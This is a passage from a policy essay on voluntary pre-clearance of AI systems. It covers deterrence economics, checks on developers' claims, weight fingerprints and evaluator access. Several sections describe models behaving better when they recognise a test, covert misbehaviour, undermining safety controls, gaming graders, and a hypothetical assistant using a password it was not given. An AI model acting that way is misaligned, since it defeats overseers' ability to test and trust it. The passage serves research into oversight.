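If a developer with a risky system applied honestly, it would incur *c* and get no clearance, so it does better not to apply. If both conditions hold, the outcome is separating.

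Suppose clearance is worth 10, and the authority detects 30% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest developers. There is no fine, and lying costs nothing extra. Before the cost of disclosure, a liar can expect to gain 7 and an honest developer 9.5. Any disclosure cost from 7 to 9.5 will therefore keep liars out while honest developers still apply.

The disclosure cost can deter the liar without deterring the honest developer only because the authority accuses liars more often than honest developers. When clearance is worth the same to both developers, the range of costs that does this has a width of (*p* − *q*)(*B* + *F*) + *k*, which here is 2.5. If the authority accused both equally often and falsification were free, the width would be zero, and no fee or fine could separate the two. The authority therefore needs some ability to detect lies about AI systems, unless falsification is expensive.

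Suppose the disclosure cost is only 2. A liar would expect to gain 5, so the authority needs some other deterrent. A fine of about 16.7 would be enough, because the liar has a 30% chance of paying it. A falsification cost of 5 would also be enough, without a fine. The table compares these options and adds a small developer that has a safe system but values clearance at only 3.

| Deterrent | Disclosure cost | Falsification cost | Fine | Expected gain for the safe developer | Expected gain for the small safe developer |
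|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cost for everyone | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | −4.15, so it stays out |
| Fine | 2 | 0 | 16.7 | 6.7 | About 0 |
| Cost of lying | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7.5 | 0.85 |

A liar gains nothing under the high disclosure cost, the fine or the falsification cost, but an honest developer's gain differs greatly among them. The high disclosure cost uses up most of the value of clearance to an honest developer. Ten safe applicants would spend a total of 70 instead of 20, and the extra 50 would not improve safety unless the additional work also improved their systems. The fine is less wasteful, but when it deters liars, only honest developers that suffer false alarms pay it, which costs each honest applicant about 0.8 on average. If the falsification cost is high enough, nobody pays it, because the developers that would have to pay it don't apply.

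A falsification cost that is too low to deter can also be wasteful. With a disclosure cost of 2 and a falsification cost of 3, a liar still expects to gain 2, so it applies and spends 3 to deceive the authority. Skreta and Perez-Richet, in *Test Design Under Falsification*, find a similar problem when the party being tested can secretly falsify the test's inputs. The authority's best test may lead that party to spend heavily on falsification. The party would be better off under the best test that is immune to falsification.

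### Small firms and unequal rewards

The small developer in the table has a safe system, but the high disclosure cost shuts it out because clearance is worth less to it than the application costs. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a policy group that warns against technology-specific regulation of AI, similarly argues that smaller firms cannot easily absorb fixed compliance costs, which therefore act as barriers to entry. A voluntary scheme does not bar a small firm from the market. But if hospitals or banks began to buy only cleared systems, the firm would lose customers because of its size, and those customers might think it had something to hide.

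The authority could charge small firms less, just as the EU's sandboxes normally admit them for free. A discount lowers the fee, but not the staff time and testing that make up most of the cost of disclosure. It also makes a false application cheaper for small firms with risky systems, so the authority would need to check those firms more closely or make lying cost them more.

The example has so far assumed that clearance is worth the same to safe and risky developers. Suppose instead that it is worth 15 to the risky developer and 10 to the safe one. Without a fine, no disclosure cost works, because it must reach 10.5 to deter the risky developer from lying, and the safe developer drops out above 9.5. A fine lowers the risky developer's expected gain, before the disclosure cost, by more than it lowers the safe developer's. With a fine of 4, both expect 9.3, so only a disclosure cost of 9.3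 works, and it leaves the safe developer with no net gain. With a fine of 10, any disclosure cost from 7.5 to 9 works.

Raising the cost of falsification would again burden honest applicants less. With a disclosure cost of 2 and a falsification cost of 8.5, a liar gains nothing even without a fine, while an honest developer keeps 7.5.

Officials would rarely know what clearance is worth to each applicant. If they set a disclosure cost of 7 for everyone, a safe developer with 5 to gain would not apply, and a risky one with 20 to gain would still lie. Officials can partly avoid this by tying the penalty for lying to the benefit, as the IRS does when it revokes an advance pricing agreement retroactively.

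### Which costs of AI disclosure fall on liars

A review delays every applicant. If a new system would earn its developer $20 million a month, a 30-day review costs the developer about $20 million, whether or not the system is safe. A company about to lose its lead to a competitor loses more, but that has little to do with whether it is honest. Delay is one of the most wasteful costs of disclosure because customers have to wait too.

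Most staff time is a disclosure cost too. Engineers have to run tests, answer questions and explain how the system works. The extra time that lying can take belongs to the falsification cost. Someone has to invent results and make them consistent with the rest of the file, whereas an honest company can often submit records it already keeps.

The risk of exposing secrets is harder to classify. Any developer would worry that a competitor might learn how it trains its systems, so this risk is part of the disclosure cost. A dishonest developer would also worry that officials will find an incriminating message in its files. That risk is part of the detection probability, so also counting it as a falsification cost would count it twice.

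Independent replication, in which an outside laboratory repeats the developer's tests, can add to both costs. Every applicant pays for the laboratory's time. A liar's falsification cost also rises, because it must train and engineer a system that refuses 99% of the requests during the test, instead of just writing 99% in its application.

How much the cost rises depends on who chooses the tests. If an outside laboratory only repeated the five runs Larkfield selected, Larkfield would pay for the laboratory but spend almost nothing extra on deceiving it. If the laboratory chose its own wording for the requests, Larkfield would have to make the assistant perform well on requests it had not seen.

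An honest developer can easily get an officer to sign an attestation. The officer may want staff to check the file first, but signing then takes a minute. A dishonest developer has to find someone who will knowingly risk prosecution, or deceive its officer by keeping false records inside the company. The penalty for signing a false statement counts as a fine under the two conditions, even if it falls on an individual rather than the company. The difficulty of getting the false statement signed is a falsification cost, which the company bears whether or not anyone detects the lie.

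Only a developer that is hiding something needs to pay its employees to stay silent. Suppose twenty people at Larkfield know about the trial in which the assistant used an administrator's password. If Larkfield leaves the trial out of its application and has to spend $250,000 per person on bonuses or settlements to keep them quiet, the lie costs $5 million, the same as the falsification cost that deterred the liar in the example. Any of the twenty could still talk despite the payments, so a secret is also easier to detect when more people know it.

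Some kinds of misrepresentation are harder than others. To replace the 84% in Larkfield's log with 99%, the developer must alter records and involve the engineers who made them. To hide the password trial, it only has to leave the trial out of its application. Selecting the best five runs requires thirty-five extra runs, which may cost very little. A dishonest developer will choose the easiest lie that gets it a clearance, so if an authority makes logs hard to alter but never asks about internal incidents, developers may just omit facts instead of falsifying them.

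Requirements are therefore most useful when an honest developer can meet them with what it already has but a liar would need help from others. For example, officials could ask for the developer's cloud computing bill and compare it with the number of tests reported. Larkfield could forward the genuine bill in minutes. To hide thirty-five runs, it would have to forge the bill, persuade the provider to change it, or invent another use for the computing power. A few such requirements may deter more lies than a much longer application form.

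### Fryer's two regulatory tracks

A regulator could also offer developers a choice of rules and learn from what they choose. The Harvard economist Roland Fryer argues for this approach in a March 2026 article, *The Economics of Regulating AI*. He writes that regulators often cannot observe a company's true costs, motives or daily behaviour, and that companies take advantage of this. He thinks current AI laws place much the same burden on everyone without revealing which companies are dangerous. He says that companies he works with have abandoned hiring algorithms that chose on merit better than people did, because the legal risk was not worth it. If so, the law drove out good systems, as an excessive disclosure cost would.

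Under his proposal, a company on the first track would get lighter rules in return for full transparency to a certified auditor. A company on the second track could keep its files closed but would face strict liability, paying for the harm its system caused even if it had been careful. The penalties would match the cost to society. A safe company should choose the first track because it has little to hide, and a risky one should choose the second because the audit would be ruinous for it. Officials would learn which companies were risky from the track each one chose.

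The two conditions show how accurate the auditor would have to be. In the earlier example, the safe company expects to cause $5 million in damages and the risky one $100 million. Suppose, for simplicity, that the transparent track spares them all liability and costs $3 million to join. If the auditor had a 30% chance of catching the risky company, the fine would have to be about $223 million to stop that company from joining. But with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a fine that large would cost the safe company about $11 million on average, so both companies would choose strict liability over the transparent track.

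The safe company would join only if the fine were no more than $35 million. With a fine of that size, the auditor would have to detect about 72% of lies to deter the risky company. The required rate is so high because strict liability costs the safe company little and the risky company a great deal, so the risky company has far more to gain by escaping it. A transparent track that left some liability in place would be easier to protect from false applications. Fryer's menu therefore still requires good audits, but it lets officials concentrate them on the companies that claim to be safe.

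Strict liability also has less effect on companies that can't pay for the damage they cause. A start-up with $20 million in assets can lose no more than that, even if its system causes $500 million in damage. If the chance of such an accident is 20%, the start-up's expected loss under strict liability is $4 million, while society's is $100 million. Liability may therefore not deter it from choosing the second track, which it can do without lying. Compulsory insurance could correct this if insurers could judge the risk well enough to price it.

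The proposal's main weakness is that a company may not know whether its system is safe. Start-ups in particular are often still learning what their systems can do. A company that wrongly believes its system is safe will join the transparent track in good faith, and if the auditor then finds the danger, a fine would punish an honest mistake. A cautious company with a safe system might choose strict liability, and officials would wrongly conclude that the system is dangerous.

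Suppose a start-up that can pay its debts thinks its system is equally likely to be safe or risky. Under strict liability it expects to pay $52.5 million. If it joins the transparent track honestly, it pays $3 million for the audit and has a 50% chance of learning that it must accept $100 million in expected damages, for an expected total of $53 million, so it gains nothing by finding out. But if it could repair the danger for $10 million and then receive clearance, its expected cost would fall to $8 million. A fine of $35 million for every company that turned out to be wrong about its system would raise that to $25.5 million, and a start-up that couldn't survive the fine might prefer not to find out.

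A company in this position needs to test its system before it declares anything. It could do so in a sandbox and choose a track after the trial. Even then, the choice would only show what the company believed at the time. A developer that honestly chose the transparent track could cut its safety team six months later, and the auditor would have to notice the change.

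## Can anyone check what a developer says?

A fine or an application cost can keep dishonest developers out only if the authority accuses them more often than it accuses honest ones. For AI systems, whether it can do this depends on the kind of misrepresentation and how much the developer lets the authority see.

### False scores, missing incidents and selected results

Larkfield's invented refusal rate is the easiest misrepresentation to catch. An evaluator can send the assistant the same requests and count the refusals. If the true rate is 84%, about 16 of every 100 requests will succeed instead of one, so a small sample is enough. Detecting a smaller lie takes a larger sample. With 100 requests, an evaluator could hardly tell a rate of 98% from one of 99%, but with 5,000 the difference would be about 50 failures. Rare failures are even harder to detect. If the assistant writes working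 malware once in 10,000 attempts, a test of 5,000 requests will miss it about 61% of the time, and criminals can make more attempts than that.

Repeating the developer's test also fails as a check if Larkfield trained the assistant on the same requests. The assistant might then refuse 99% of those requests but only 86% of new ones. The new requests may also be harder, so an evaluator who accused Larkfield on this evidence alone could be wrong. The evaluator could test other companies' models on both sets. If those models do equally well on both, Larkfield's training is the more likely explanation.

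Fresh tests also have to suit the system. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and questioned them as a user would. An assistant that runs software needs a test with files and tools, and perhaps an administrator's password left where the assistant might find it.

With such a test, an evaluator might come across the behaviour that Larkfield left out of its application. To show that Larkfield already knew about it, the evaluator needs different evidence, such as an incident report, a log of internal use or an employee who was there. Records kept outside the safety team are especially useful because the people hiding the trial may forget about them. For example, the computer that the assistant entered would have recorded the login, and a technician may have changed the password the next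 day. Employees can tell the evaluator which of several million log entries to read, if they feel safe talking.

If Larkfield submitted only the best five of its forty runs, testing with new wordings would produce roughly the average result it had left out. An authority could also ask developers to register their tests before running them, so that the thirty-five missing results would be obvious. Larkfield could get round this by doing all forty runs first and registering only the wordings that worked, so officials would still want to see the computing bill, which would include the unregistered runs.

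### From a model's answers to a company's files

Many outside evaluators see only a model's output. When the nonprofit METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it could query the final model and a version called "railfree", and it could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also supplied updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR relied much more on the company's word for those answers than for the model's behavior, which it could test itself.

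A few weeks later, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, attempted a deeper check by each sending one researcher into OpenAI between July 21 and August 11, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and required them to use its devices. They found several weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring, which they could hardly have discovered by questioning a model from outside.

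The table shows what evaluators can learn as they get more access. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds.

| Access | What it can expose | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the release version | False scores, weak safeguards, changes after release | Abilities behind the refusals; the developer's own results |
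| Answers without safeguards, with the reasoning visible | Dangerous abilities; signs that the model suspects a test | Whether customers will get the same model; internal incidents |
| Weights and earlier versions | Abilities that appear after a little more training; whether two copies are identical | Which tests the developer ran, and why it made its choices |
| Training data, code and logs | Discarded runs; training on the test questions; gaps where someone deleted records | Anything that nobody recorded |
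| Staff and internal messages | Near-accidents, doubts and pressure to finish early | What employees don't know or won't say |

Giving outside researchers more access does not guarantee that they will detect more. The researchers OpenAI let investigate the July attack, in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they handed a large part of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers wrote that these agents had significantly worse judgment than people, and one said the agents' output often left out key details. A company could therefore try to hide something from such a team by giving it everything at once.

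In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) assume that a regulator sees only a model's outputs, because trade-secret protection often keeps the rest private, and they treat rules about a model's internal properties as unenforceable. That assumption is sensible for a law covering thousands of ordinary products but too pessimistic for frontier models, since OpenAI has already let outsiders read some of its code. Still, output tests are the only ones an evaluator can run without the developer's consent, and sometimes without its knowledge. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR lists its evaluations, including one of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, from June 2025, that had no company involvement.

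### The model tested and the model released

Even a flawless evaluation is of little use if the developer then releases a different model. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score on LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The version that earned the score, and second place, was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation and that the public could not download. When LMArena later listed the version Meta had released, it ranked around 32nd.

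Meta had disclosed in its announcement that the leaderboard entry was an "experimental chat version", but a reader who saw the score beside the new model's name would naturally have connected the two. LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters, and LMArena changed its own policies. Outsiders noticed the difference quickly because they could use both versions and compare the answers. In a confidential government review, only officials and the developer would see the version under test, so officials would have to compare it with the released version themselves.

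The model that outsiders test can also differ from the one the public gets without any attempt to mislead, because developers keep working on a model during testing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. An evaluator that spends three weeks on an early version may have two days for the final one. OpenAI (2026) said in August that some cyber tests use versions with lowered safeguards, which also differ from what the public gets.

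OpenAI said that it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's protections against cyber misuse, and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. The British AISI could not properly test the final configuration to verify this, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI's account may well have been accurate, but customers received a different configuration from the one AISI had tested, and only the company could vouch for the changes.

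The gap can widen after release. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined whether outsiders could link a published safety evaluation to the system customers were using. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, on up to 29 questions about versions, change records and safety evaluations. They also looked at seven hosting services, such as Amazon's Bedrock, that run other companies' models.

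All nine companies gave their models dated or numbered names, and seven published numerical safety results. None offered a way to verify that the model answering a customer was the one in the safety report. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had evaluated, though its report also included some results from other internal versions. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 used product-line names and did not link them to the version dated August 7, 2025, that customers could call. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over nineteen months.

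Abraham and Bucknall could see only what companies disclose, so they did not measure how often anyone secretly changed a model or whether the changes made it less safe. One person did the scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence. An authority with an agreement could demand records that the public never sees. The study still shows that customers, journalists and rivals are poorly placed to report a secret change, so a pre-clearance scheme cannot count on outsiders for this part of its checking.

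Contracts make it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims. Six of the nine companies had terms that either banned benchmarking (scoring a model on standard tests) or restricted competing uses broadly enough to discourage it. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under a clause restricting competing uses, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

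An outsider with permission could send Larkfield's assistant the same few hundred requests every week and look for a shift in its answers, but a shift would show only that something had changed, not what. Customers would notice a new web browser on the first day, but a slightly weaker filter against malware could go unnoticed for months.

### Fingerprints of model weights

Officials could tie a clearance to a single model with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string. Changing even one of the billions of numbers, or weights, in a model's file produces a completely different string, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to build another file that matches the original's string. A developer can give officials the string without exposing secrets because it reveals nothing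 useful about the weights.

Suppose evaluators calculate the fingerprint of the copy of Larkfield's model that they test, and officials write it into the clearance. On release day, an inspector calculates the fingerprint of the copy on Larkfield's servers. If Larkfield has removed the extra safety training to make the model faster, the two fingerprints will differ, and the inspector can see that without understanding how the model works.

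Replicate, a hosting service in Abraham and Bucknall's sample, identifies each version of a system by a hash and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can check later that a system is identical to the one it tested. No other company in the sample offered this. The technique is old and requires few resources, and Abraham and Bucknall attribute its absence to companies' choices about what to expose rather than to any fundamental technical obstacle.

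The inspector is still needed when a model runs on the developer's own servers. Customers receive answers but never see the weights, so Larkfield could publish the right fingerprint and run a different model. It could also keep the approved copy on the server the inspector visits and send most customers' requests elsewhere. Surprise visits would make this riskier, as would hardware that reports which model it is running in a way the developer cannot forge, if officials trusted the hardware.

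A matching fingerprint also does not cover most of what surrounds the weights. A developer can change the model's standing instructions, the filters on its answers, the tools it can use or the rules that decide which model handles a request, all without changing the weights. Larkfield's web browser, for example, would not alter the fingerprint. Officials could also fingerprint the instructions and filters, but these may change every few days.

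A model's fingerprint can change even when its behaviour barely does. This happens, for example, when companies store weights in a less precise form to save money. If every mismatch ended the clearance, developers would either stop making routine improvements or stop applying. Abraham and Bucknall instead suggest three triggers. A marked change in abilities or refusals would require a new evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documents, and a change to a component such as a filter would go into a log that the developer must disclose. Their thresholds are only illustrative, and they concede that developers might tune models to the standard tests while behaviour drifts in ways the tests don't measure.

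Fingerprints can protect test records too. If Larkfield sent officials the hash of its log every evening, any later change to an old entry would leave the log no longer matching the hash they held. This would have exposed the change from 84% to 99% six months afterwards, but it would not have stopped an engineer from writing 99% in the first place.

### When a model recognises a test

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Models can sometimes detect a test and behave differently. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. Special training cut the rate of covert misbehaviour in two OpenAI models from around 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they were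 being tested, and the researchers showed that recognising the test lowered the rate. Some of the improvement may therefore appear only in tests.

The problem has persisted in later models. In November 2026, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* reported that its joint work with OpenAI had demonstrated how awareness of evaluation and oversight affects what models do. That work also showed that, over the course of a common kind of training, models can increasingly favour what a grader seems to reward over what the user asked for. Evaluators now check directly whether models recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists this among the things Apollo assessed in Meta's Muse Spark in May 2026.

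An honest developer can therefore submit results that are complete and accurate but still misleading. Suppose Larkfield reports all forty runs, in which its assistant refused 99% of harmful requests, partly because the requests looked like a test. Six months later, the rate in ordinary use turns out to be 90%. An official who compared only the two numbers might wrongly conclude that Larkfield had lied and fine it.

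The access that helps expose lies also helps show when a model recognises a test. An evaluator who can read the model's reasoning can count how often it mentions a test, and check whether refusals are less common when it doesn't. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what drives the answer, which researchers do not take for granted. Evaluators can also build tests from records of real work, which makes them harder to recognise. Officials could ask applicants to report signs of test recognition along with their scores. This would help the authority judge how far to trust the results, and a developer that saw such signs but didn't report them would have made a material omission.

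### A mechanism for keeping out non-compliant providers

Singh and colleagues ask whether a regulator could get every non-compliant provider to stay out of the market by choice and every compliant one to enter, so that it wouldn't have to catch anyone. They call this the perfect market outcome, and it is close to the separating outcome in the previous section. Their regulator has no access to the company's files and knows that a good model can do badly on a small test by chance.

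In their mechanism, a provider pays an entry fee, *C*, and picks a licence from a menu. Each licence caps the price the provider may charge at a level that depends on how its model performs in tests and never exceeds *R*. The regulator designs the menu so that a non-compliant provider can expect to earn no more than *C* from any licence, while a compliant provider can expect to earn more than *C* from at least one. The provider knows more about its model than the regulator does, so it can judge whether it is likely to earn more than the fee.

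The simplest licence pays *R* for passing a test and nothing for failing. One of the paper's experiments uses a fee of 15 and a maximum payment of 250. At those figures, the regulator needs a test that a non-compliant provider passes no more than 6% of the time, because 6% of 250 is 15. A compliant provider that passes only half the time can still expect a payment of 125. The fee therefore lets the regulator tolerate some test errors in both directions.

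When results arrive over time, the licence can work like a series of bets. The provider starts with a stake equal to the fee and chooses how much to bet on each result. The stake grows when a result beats the standard and shrinks when one falls short. A provider whose model does not meet the standard cannot expect to profit, however it bets.

The paper's main result is that such a menu exists if and only if the set of non-compliant results is closed and convex (a "credal set"). "Convex" means that any random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant. "Closed" means, roughly, that the set includes its boundary, so a model exactly at the limit fails.

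Some rules don't meet this condition. Suppose a rule requires an error rate below 10% on medical questions and below 10% on legal ones. Model G makes errors on 2% of the medical questions and 15% of the legal ones, and model H does the reverse, so both break the rule. But a provider that sends each question to G or H at random, with equal probability, has an error rate of 8.5% on both subjects and complies.

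No licence can admit a provider that uses the mixture and still keep out both G and H when used alone. The provider's expected earnings from the mixture are the average of what it would earn from G and from H. If it can't recover the fee with either model alone, it can't with the mixture either, and the regulator has shut out a provider that meets its rule. If the regulator makes the licence generous enough for the mixture, the provider can also profit from using G or H alone.

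The result matters because regulators like checklists. A provider that must pass every item on a list is non-compliant if it fails any one of them, and the set of non-compliant providers is then usually not convex, even if the set that fails each item is. Singh and colleagues suggest two ways out. The regulator can ban the mixtures too, but this also turns away an honest provider whose single model scores 8.5% on both subjects. Or it can replace the list with a weighted average, which might let very good medical answers make up for poor legal ones. A safety regulator would have good reason to refuse a weighted average if one of the items were help with biological weapons.

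The paper tests these ideas in three small experiments. In the first, a naive regulator bans three patterns of results and checks a provider against each of them separately. A provider that mixes all three in equal parts gets a licence, because the mixture differs from each pattern. A regulator that also bans mixtures of the patterns keeps that provider out.

The second experiment uses photographs of birds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water, so a model can score well by using the background. The researchers trained one model in the ordinary way, which often leads to that shortcut, and another by a method that resists it. After an initial 300 samples, the second model's licence grew to the maximum of 250, while the first model never earned back its fee of 15. The difference came mostly from hard pictures, such as waterbirds on land.

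The third is a simulation of fairness between two groups. The regulator had no list of unfair models and let providers bet on their own results. Unfair providers could not expect to profit. But the measure tended to overstate the gap between the groups, so some fair providers near the limit might also stay out.

These are classifiers and simulations, which are very different from a frontier model. The mechanism also needs a regulator that can cap what a provider earns, and no voluntary scheme has that power. According to the paper, penalties tied to the results could replace licences. In pre-clearance, the value of the clearance could serve as the maximum price and the cost of disclosure as the fee, as long as risky developers rarely passed.

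The larger difficulty is that the guarantee covers only the model that produced the evidence. If Larkfield can submit one model and sell another, or if its assistant behaves better whenever it recognises a test, the guarantee does not cover what customers use. The regulator therefore still needs inspectors and fingerprints, but a menu of licences reduces what they have to check, because the regulator no longer needs the developer's own account of its results.

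### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On November 16 the company announced agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company said these agreements also supported its commitments under the White House Accord.

Apollo Research has the most detailed terms. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether its models try to undermine their own safety controls. It will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo may see selected unreleased models and earlier versions, relevant training data, monitoring systems and records of behaviour OpenAI had flagged. According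 to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), the access covers only the models, periods and questions the two sides agree on. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the study is narrower than METR had proposed. They have agreed in principle to a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't agreed on its scope.

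Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. In early 2027, a further review of about eight weeks is planned to look at how the results influence decisions to release models. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training and find faults. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it also plans to publish what it learns.

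Apollo will publish two reports under terms that the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect what they can judge. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Transluce, by contrast, may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

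ITPro does not say who pays the four organisations. OpenAI bears at least some of the cost, because it supplies the computing power and tools that Apollo and Transluce need. Goodfire's position is the most awkward. thezvi compares its role to contract work and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

### Can a developer choose its own examiners?

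The developer has considerable influence over these assessments. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the team and chooses which employees they may speak to, according to Mother Jones. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in the same report that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

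thezvi adds that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For a pre-clearance authority, that may be the most serious gap. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. An evaluator with that task starts from what the developer has chosen to claim, and an omission is by definition something it has not claimed.

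OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list. Some limits also have a legitimate purpose. According to CNA, AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, and an employer has a duty to protect its staff's private messages. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, as is common with security flaws. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets rules for the evaluators, including disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

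The publication terms have improved quickly, at least for Apollo. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. After the summer pilot, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. By November, Apollo had won the right to explain such removals. Readers who know that evidence is missing can give the conclusion less weight instead of mistaking a partial report for a complete one.

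An evaluator's reputation also gives it a reason to resist pressure. If it became known for hiding bad findings, nobody would believe its good ones, and it would soon be useless even to the developers that hired it. METR and Redwood said publicly that they had not verified OpenAI's repairs, which a company would not want reported in the news. But an evaluator also has to keep the developer's goodwill, as a paid auditor does, because it cannot work without access.

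Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed criticised the arrangement. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman had already promised them employee-like access. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the dismissals was improper sharing of information during outside safety work. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, current employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator anything the company has not approved.

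Guha and colleagues warned that relying on outside audits means trusting auditors to be independent and accurate, and called both notoriously difficult to ensure. The competence of OpenAI's evaluators is less in doubt than their freedom to investigate. An authority could give evaluators some of that freedom by choosing them and setting the scope itself, and letting the developer object only to people with a conflict of interest.

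Who chooses the interviewees could make a large difference. Suppose 200 people at Larkfield work on the assistant and 20 of them know about the password trial. If the evaluator picks five of the 200 at random, the chance of reaching at least one who knows is about 41%. With fifteen, it is about 80%, though people who know may still say nothing. If Larkfield draws up the list and leaves all 20 off it, the chance is zero however many people the evaluator interviews.

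## What happens now to a developer that misleads a regulator?

An evaluator who interviews the right employee might prove that Larkfield hid the password trial. Executive Order 14409 sets no penalty for that, so any punishment would depend on other laws, most of them written without pre-clearance in mind. These laws generally make it easier to punish a false answer to a direct question than to punish silence.

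### Lying to federal officials

Under the federal false-statements statute, 18 U.S.C. 1001, it is a crime to make a materially false statement, use a document one knows to be false, or conceal a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device" in any matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The statute applies even if the developer's disclosure was voluntary and unsworn. A statement is material if it could influence an official's decision, even if the official didn't believe it.

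If Larkfield's head of safety told CAISI that the assistant refused 99% of malicious requests, knowing that the log showed 84%, she could face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The company could be fined up to $500,000, twice what it gained, or twice what its victims lost, whichever is greatest. Only the Justice Department can bring these charges, and it must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the person acted "knowingly and willfully". A manager who passes on a wrong number commits no crime if she believes it is right. Courts can treat a person who deliberately avoided learning a fact as having known it, but only if she already thought it was probably true.

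Omissions are harder to punish than false statements. In 2002 David Safavian, an official at the General Services Administration, asked the agency's ethics office whether he could join the lobbyist Jack Abramoff on a golf trip to Scotland. He didn't mention that Abramoff had asked him for help with two of the agency's properties. A jury convicted him of concealment, among other charges, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in 2008, holding that someone who voluntarily asks for ethics advice has no legal duty to disclose every relevant fact. A second jury then convicted him of making false statements.

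Larkfield could make the same argument about the password trial. But if the application asked for every time the assistant had used a password it hadn't been given, and Larkfield wrote "none", that answer would be a false statement. An authority can therefore make many omissions punishable by asking specific questions and requiring applicants to certify that their answers are complete.

### State laws on frontier developers

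California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, and may not misstate whether they follow it.

The ban applies no matter who hears the statement, so it could cover what a developer tells federal testers, or private verifiers under SB 813, which has no such penalty of its own.

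The attorney general does not have to prove that the developer meant to deceive anyone, but the ban exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose Larkfield incorrectly announces that its assistant cannot help anyone attack a power grid. If Larkfield had tested the assistant carefully for two weeks, the exception would probably protect it. If it had tested for only one afternoon, its belief might have been sincere but unreasonable, in which case the exception would not apply. The ban can therefore apply to a developer that keeps its tests short to avoid bad news, whereas a prosecutor would find it difficult to bring that case under the federal statute.

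Large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. Legislators originally set the maximum at $10 million. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists that reduction among several late changes, along with the good-faith exception and a narrower definition of the incidents developers must report.

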